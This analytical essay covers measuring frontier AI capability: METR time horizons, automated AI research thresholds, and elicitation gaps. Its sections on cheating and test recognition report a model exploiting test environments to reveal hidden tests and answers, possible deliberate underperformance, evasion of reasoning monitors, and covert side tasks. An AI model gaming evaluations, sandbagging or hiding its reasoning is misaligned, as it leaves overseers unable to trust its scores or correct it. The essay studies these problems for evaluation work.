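Most benchmark scores describe only one set of tasks, so a 40% score on bug fixing may not be comparable to a 40% score on expense claims. METR puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. The measure has become one of the best known in AI, and it is based almost entirely on software tasks of the kind developers train for most.

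### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of time-horizon estimates, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has to rely on experts' estimates of the length.

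The people METR hires are new to each project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten to twenty. It can take this form:

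chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

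### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR also estimates an 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For GPT-5 this was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread that relays METR's figures. GPT-5's 50% horizon was therefore about 5.5 times as long.

Those two numbers are enough to find β. An 80% chance of success requires (25/137)^β to equal 1/4, which gives a β of about 0.81. The formula then predicts success at other lengths:

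| Time the task takes people | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

This curve is shallow. If β were 2, GPT-5 would complete 80% of 68-minute tasks but only about 8% of eight-hour tasks. With a shallow curve, task length predicts the model's success poorly, because the model fails at some short tasks and completes some long ones. Uneven training may be one reason for the shallow curve, since a model that has practised one kind of task may complete long examples of it and still fail at short tasks of another kind. Errors in the human completion times would also flatten the curve.

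The relevant horizon depends on the use. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs high reliability, and even the 80% horizon may overstate the length of tasks it can delegate. An attacker who can retry until something works may accept a success rate of 50% or less. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 30-second figure in the table is therefore only an extrapolation.

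### A trend that outgrew its tasks

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The models were mostly the same in both calculations, so most of the change came from the tasks. The horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

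| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates, made before it corrected a calculation error in March. The last row is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

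The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to find the limit of its ability, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR is also less certain how long the longer tasks take humans. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and the rest had estimates.

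Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, but the result still surprised her. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

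METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. These are press accounts of a measurement that METR itself calls difficult, so the exact rate deserves less confidence than the finding that growth has continued.

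### The tasks developers train for

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored so that they are fair to both people and models. These properties also make the tasks suitable for reinforcement learning. METR keeps some tasks private, which helps keep models from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still buy or generate thousands of similar tasks to train on.

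Developers also have a reason to train for the kind of software tasks METR uses. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores. Even a developer that ignored METR would probably improve its score by training models for coding customers. The trend therefore measures how fast models improve at tasks that get heavy, deliberate training. Other capabilities may not improve at the same pace.

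Some of the recent speed may come from rapid growth in spending on this training. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues this and predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest. If the 3.6-month figure is right, this slowdown had not begun by November 2026, but the explanation could still be correct because the forecast runs through 2027.

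In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked for similar trends in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. It used existing benchmarks, though the data for many of them were less reliable, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a model had a 12-hour horizon in software, a horizon a hundred times shorter in other work would be about seven minutes.

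This is evidence that progress extends beyond software. It is weaker evidence that skills improve without targeted training, because companies also train specifically for driving and computer use. A better test would compare areas with similar tasks but very different amounts of training. Outsiders can't easily do this without knowing what developers trained for.

### Messier work

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR's researchers had acknowledged. The agent doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone, it rarely has to ration a limited resource, and single mistakes are seldom penalized. Automatic scoring also leaves little room for judgment about what makes a solution good.

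Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That may be a fair criticism of how people use the chart, but the measurement still has value, because a model that can complete long software tasks without help is useful to programmers and to some attackers, regardless of how well it does office work.

METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original set. METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. One would expect this drop if some code passes its tests but is poorly engineered. Maintainers may reject such code, so if training rewards only passing tests, scores may rise faster than the share of work that maintainers would accept.

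Results on two of the open-ended tasks in the November update also suggest that judgment lags behind coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes both. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result would be more informative if we knew what share of human proposals METR's staff would have found useful, since most ideas for new evaluations may be poor whoever has them.

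Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company figures that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's benchmark would be 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam adjusted OpenAI's number himself to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

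The two kinds of minutes differ, however, because METR's times come from people new to the project. Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster, and a full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about four and three times. Success rates also vary by type of work within one company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code to serve models.

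### What outside evaluators can add

If developers have already trained a model heavily for software tasks, better tools from an outside evaluator may add little to its performance. METR looked at a similar question in March 2024, when it tried to find out how much of an agent's performance came from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 and how much more METR could add with modest effort.

The team used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including coding problems, server repairs, simple games and questions that required web research. The team started with the base model in simple software that let it run commands, then put later releases of GPT-4 into the same software, and finally improved the software.

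| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple software | 5% |
| GPT-4 after post-training (June 2023), simple software | 30% |
| The same model with METR's best software | 38% |

Before rounding, OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's improvements added 8 points, which could be due to chance. METR's best version had tools for editing files and browsing, and it proposed eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

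Both gains are uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so it may have overestimated the effect of OpenAI's training. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, so full access to the weights might have produced a larger gain than 8 points. METR also warned that its tasks were not especially dangerous. Dangerous skills might be further from what OpenAI had trained for, and easy improvements to them might remain.

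These results support the argument that outsiders gain little from spending months on prompts and tools, because the developer's next round of post-training will soon improve performance more. The argument is most convincing for coding, where developers invest heavily in both the models and the software around them. It is less convincing for running a business or operating unfamiliar programs, where perhaps nobody has made a comparable effort yet.

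METR made a partial check when it moved to new evaluation software in January 2026, running five models on the original tasks with both the old system and the new one. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old system and 270 with the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a significant difference, and both did better with the old system. On the enlarged set of tasks, three models each had nearly the same horizon with both systems.

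This comparison does not repeat the 2024 experiment, because two ordinary systems can give similar results while both miss something a determined attacker would find. But OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had a similar outcome. None of several extra methods added more than four points in cybersecurity.

There are clear exceptions. Better tools greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score at exploiting buffer overflows, and a higher step limit greatly raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on OSWorld 2.0. In the 2024 experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model. A poor set-up can easily leave a large elicitation gap, even if a competent one leaves only a small gap. For skills that developers train heavily, checking for faults in the set-up is probably a better use of time than inventing elaborate new tools.

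### When a model cheats

A model that learned to reward hack during training may also do so in an evaluation, and the evaluator then has to decide how to score the result.

In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

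| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At a doubling time of 89 days, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 13 months of progress.

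None of these rules suits every purpose. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work, but it may understate capability, since the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It also biases the remaining data if models cheat more often on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

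The cheating is also evidence of capability, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some skill at security. Evaluators may learn little from it about the skill the task was meant to measure, but they could score it separately as an exploit.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Because its own test had failed, METR, an independent evaluator, had to rely partly on the developer's results. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

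Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the cheating, because a successful trick that the developer misses gets the same reward as honest work. METR did not establish that it was the cause, and notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A developer can reduce the problem by repairing its graders and penalising the tricks it detects, but a model might then learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

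METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating, but any cheating they miss counts as a success. Future scores would therefore be harder to trust if models learned to hide their cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious. It said it could become more worried if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

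### When a model recognises a test

A model may also realize it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Reinforcement learning is likely to encourage this because training tasks look much like tests. Both usually have a self-contained problem, a set of tools and a hidden grader. A model that can infer what kind of grader it faces will tend to earn more reward, and the habit may carry over to evaluations. But successive releases differ in many ways, so comparing two versions of Astra cannot show how much of the increase came from this training. Comparing snapshots from a single training run would be more informative.

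A model that recognises a test might still do the task normally. It might also try harder than it would for an ordinary user, search for weaknesses in the grader, or hold back on a dangerous task. These behaviours can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so an evaluator can't correct for recognition by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose. The scores alone aren't enough to tell, because chance or a change in the training mix could also cause a small drop.

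Evaluators can make a test look more like ordinary work, but only to a point, because the task must have a clear answer, run safely and start from the same state each time. They can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which often shows signs that the model has recognized the test. This works only if the model writes down what influences it, and OpenAI found in its tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some cases.

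## Automated AI research as a goal and a danger threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build AI that can do AI research, and their safety policies list the same ability as a danger. In cybersecurity, a developer can try to train a model for defence and limit its training for attack. It is harder to separate the useful and dangerous parts of AI research, because the same work that makes models better could also make them improve too fast for people to control.

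### An intern now, a researcher by 2028

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two deadlines in October 2025, predicting a research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

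By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It also counts running time, so an agent that works all day and fails adds as much to the ratio as one that succeeds.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, who works under direction. But the agents were still far from independent researchers, since they usually needed help with tasks of this length and did very little high-level planning.

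OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper and help with safety research. It also says it does not yet know how to safely reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post about the growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

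### Where the policies draw the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

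OpenAI's September post does not relate the research intern to either level. The intern might reach High even if it is less capable than a mid-career engineer, as the name suggests, because High depends on the effect on researchers' work. A researcher who supervises several interns at once might gain as much as one with a single experienced assistant.

Anthropic restates its own threshold in the system card for Claude Opus 5. A model crosses it if either of these is true:

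- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration", probably because of automated AI research.

The company's test for acceleration is a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI. It worries that progress this rapid, in AI or in a field like weapons development, could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power.

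Anthropic's twofold test looks stricter than OpenAI's fivefold one, but the companies may measure progress differently or from different starting points.

### A fast task and a slow process

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

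The company warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs will not get 52 times faster. Comparing models on the same code is more useful, but the task is easy to grade and repeat, which suits reinforcement learning. A model trained heavily on similar tasks could improve a great deal on this one without becoming much better at choosing which experiment to run.

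Even a real 52-fold gain in one part of the work may have a limited effect on the whole. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes this limit:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI made half of the work 52 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up would be 1.96, just under Anthropic's threshold. If AI made two thirds of the work only 4 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be exactly 2. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much of the research process AI speeds up, which can't be determined from even a very large speed-up on one task.

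### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring this share. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

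Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The ratings might be too generous to work by other Claude models, or might underestimate how much a supervisor contributed outside the written record. People could check for these errors by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

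The index also cannot directly measure how much faster research has become, because some of the work Claude leads might not have happened otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic, the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If nobody would have spent four years on those errors, the fixes did not save the company four years of research.

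### Can Claude choose the next experiment?

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model's next step was better than the researcher's.

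At moments Anthropic had deliberately chosen because the researcher did badly, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence of improving judgment, but the percentages themselves are weak evidence of whether Claude's judgment is as good as a researcher's.

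Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could also tell which ideas were working because the score was fixed in advance, an advantage researchers often don't have.

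### How Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold

Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it was below the threshold. Opus 5 beat the top human benchmark on all but two of the tasks, so passing scores no longer help to rule anything out. The Anthropic card gives these results, among others:

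| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Benchmark in human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | 69.6 times | 68.5 times | Over 4 times: 4 to 8 hours |
| Speeding up code that is already optimised | 8.4 times | 14.2 times | Over 4 times: 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (lower error is better) | 4.51 | 5.68 | Below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Writing a new compiler (complex tests passed) | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90%: 40 hours |

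The two models did about equally well on the original training-code task, but Opus 5 did much better on the harder version. The original had probably become too easy to show the difference between them. Anthropic could keep making its tasks harder, but even a very hard optimisation task would leave out much of a researcher's job.

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience to judge whether Opus 5 could replace its researchers. Staff had used the model extensively before release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This evidence is relevant because the staff know the job and tried the model on real work. But whether the model is "close" is a judgment, and Anthropic doesn't describe a result that would have changed its conclusion.

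To check for acceleration, Anthropic first looked at an index that combines its benchmarks. Opus 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5, and both were above the earlier trend. Anthropic interpreted this as continuing a jump that began with Mythos Preview, but acknowledged that the evidence was not conclusive. The index measures how capable models are, so it can show faster progress but can't identify the cause.

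Anthropic then looked at internal measures of productivity and AI use, which it publishes only in part "for competitive reasons". It concluded that AI was speeding up its work considerably, mostly in engineering, but had not doubled the overall pace. It added that its staff would probably have adopted Opus 5 more eagerly if it were a big practical advance on Mythos 5.

That last argument supports only the claim that Opus 5 is similar to Mythos 5, and leaves open whether Mythos 5 was already near the threshold. To decide that, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI and how much of the difference AI caused, and choose how long a doubling must last to count as sustained. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these judgments. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic also concluded that the twofold test was not met.

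METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how much these choices matter. It found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and credited AI with most of the acceleration. If AI caused three quarters of the extra speed, the AI-attributable factor would be about 1.7, or 2.35 at the top of METR's confidence interval. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold of 2.

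### What happened when outsiders chose the problem

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert review instead of fixed scores. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. One or two of each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

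The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the agent software. They also gave the agents an extra day and asked them to make their papers more readable. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, much like the authors', but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers kept pointing out serious flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

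Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures, so the results were probably not specific to one model, though newer models may do better.

The study supports Anthropic's view that its models help more with engineering than with judgment. It is less clear how much poor judgment would slow AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that fail as independent researchers could still speed up development greatly. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

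Their results also suggest how a developer might train for judgment. The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the papers and found many of the same faults as the human experts. If such a reviewer can reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. The study can't show whether it can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

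### When the developer grades itself

A developer that trains for automated research has reasons both to exaggerate its success and to play it down. Impressive figures attract investors, customers and staff, but crossing a danger threshold means paying for stronger safeguards and may delay a release. The developer can therefore benefit from announcing rapid progress while concluding that it falls short of the threshold. Both claims can be true, but outsiders have good reason to check them.

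Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

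Five employees first chose a higher answer. When Anthropic asked them to clarify, four gave the lowest answer and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but thought following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached the next risk level.

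METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate by itself. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration, since AI might do all the experimental work while people only choose the direction. The Opus 5 card considers acceleration separately, though much of the evidence remains private.

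Anthropic responds to the demand for outside measurement by arguing that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. This is a strong argument for using internal data, but not for letting the company alone interpret it. METR's investigation shows that an outside group can work with such data. However, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review, although it removed nothing.

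The companies have promised more openness. In May 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing more about how AI tools speed up its work (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). It also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce its index with their own data and outside validation (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress publicly. Common measures would help, provided outside evaluators can see the underlying records and publish conclusions the company dislikes.

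### Why a test may come too late

A test for a sustained doubling can give a positive result only after the doubling has lasted for some time. If a developer waits six months to confirm that it has crossed the threshold, it will by then have made about as much progress as it used to make in a year. Stronger security and monitoring may take months more to build. When developers are improving a capability as fast as they can, it therefore makes sense to forecast when it will cross the threshold as well as test whether it has.

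Forecasting from the available measures is hard. If Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research in February and 26% in August, a straight line through those points would give 51% for February 2027. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near 100%, would give 92%. Neither figure would show that Claude could replace Anthropic's researchers, because AL4 still includes a human supervisor.

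Experts' predictions have not been very reliable either. Before the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents did not. Most of the group correctly expected that the agents would not produce a publishable paper. Cotra soon thought her early 2026 forecast for METR's time horizons was too low.

An imprecise forecast can still be useful. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance of crossing the threshold within a year, and the necessary safeguards take a year to build, it has reason to start now. METR recommends tracking quantities that may change before the overall pace does, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computation a given result requires). OpenAI has a public target of March 2028, but its September post does not give a probability for that date or estimate how much earlier the capability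 might arrive.

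## How evaluations should allow for deliberate training

When a developer trains heavily for a skill, its staff have already tried most of what an outside evaluator would try. The released model is probably close to the best that current methods can get from it, so the elicitation gap is small. But the developer will keep training, and the next release may be much stronger. When the developer has trained little for a skill, someone else may be able to raise the model's score a lot with modest effort. Evaluators should therefore worry mainly about the next model if a skill has been trained heavily, and about the current model if it has not.

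### How well the argument holds up

The best support for a small gap comes from gpt-oss, which already had extensive agentic training and gained almost nothing from extra cybersecurity training. OpenAI's later models illustrate the jump between releases. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a few days of tests on Astra, then unreleased, had shown "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity". OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

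The evidence about neglected skills is less clear. GLM 4.6 improved considerably after practice in Corecraft, but it had probably already had some training on office work. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether skills that have received less training improve more when a model is fine-tuned on them. A developer could do so by ranking 20 skills by how much training each had received, fine-tuning a model on each with the same budget, and comparing the gains.

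As Barnett and Thiergart warn, tests can't set a firm upper bound on what a model can do, even for a heavily trained skill. But deciding whether to release a model requires only an estimate of what people with realistic skills and budgets could get from it before the next test. Heavy investment is good evidence for that estimate, because the developer has already paid capable people to try, but it is poor evidence of what an attacker could do with a method the developer lacks.

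The argument also fails if refusals or deliberate underperformance hide a trained skill. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test in which the model has to complete a side task without revealing it. The model succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long written reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic tried better prompts and a version of the model with fewer refusals, and neither helped much. But Anthropic did not fine-tune the model for the task, so it could not rule out that the model was holding back for reasons unrelated to refusals.

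Skills can also improve without deliberate training, as Claude Opus 5's skill at writing exploits apparently did. Some neglected skills stay weak even when people try to improve them, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. Neglect is therefore a good reason to measure the elicitation gap, but evaluators shouldn't assume the gap is large.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has trained a model heavily to attack computer networks but has never trained it to solve problems in laboratory work. The model scores 30% on a test of each skill. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%, so both skills seem to be 20 percentage points below the threshold.

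Evaluators then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each skill, with the same budget, and repeat the tests. Each test has 100 tasks.

| | Network attacks (trained) | Laboratory work (neglected) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 30% | 30% |
| Score after fine-tuning | 33% | 65% |
| 95% range after fine-tuning | 24 to 42% | 56 to 74% |

Each range is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. For a score of 33% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the range extends about 9 points in either direction. The 3-point gain in network attacks could easily be due to chance. But the range for network attacks is entirely below the threshold, and the range for laboratory work is entirely above it.

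The developer can probably release this model without stronger safeguards against network attacks, but it needs to prepare for the next one. If each recent release gained 12 points on this skill, the next model would score about 45% and the one after that about 57%. With 9 points of uncertainty, even the next model could cross the threshold. The developer should start building safeguards now, test snapshots of the next model during training, and run the full test before releasing it. If the company releases a model every three months, a retest in six months would come two releases later.

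For laboratory work, the 20-point gap is too small to be a safety margin. If fine-tuning adds 35 points, the original model would have to score below 15% for the fine-tuned copy to stay under the threshold, and no more than about 5% to also allow for chance.

The right response depends on who else could do this fine-tuning. If the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it should treat the threshold as crossed and add safeguards before release. If it does neither, ordinary users can't repeat what the evaluators did, but a thief or the developer's own staff could, so the developer needs to secure the weights immediately. It should also repeat the test before releasing any later model trained on laboratory work or a related subject, without waiting for a fixed date.

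The result for laboratory work also depends on the quality of the fine-tuning. If the evaluators had used a few dozen poor training tasks, they might have added only 3 points there too and wrongly concluded that the gap was small. They should check whether the score was still rising when they stopped training, and whether better examples would have raised it further.

### Telling evaluators what the developer trained for

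Evaluators can plan tests this way only if they know which skills the developer trained for. For each dangerous skill and closely related skills, they need to know roughly how many training tasks and how much compute the developer used, and which tests those tasks resembled. They also need to know what the developer avoided or filtered out.

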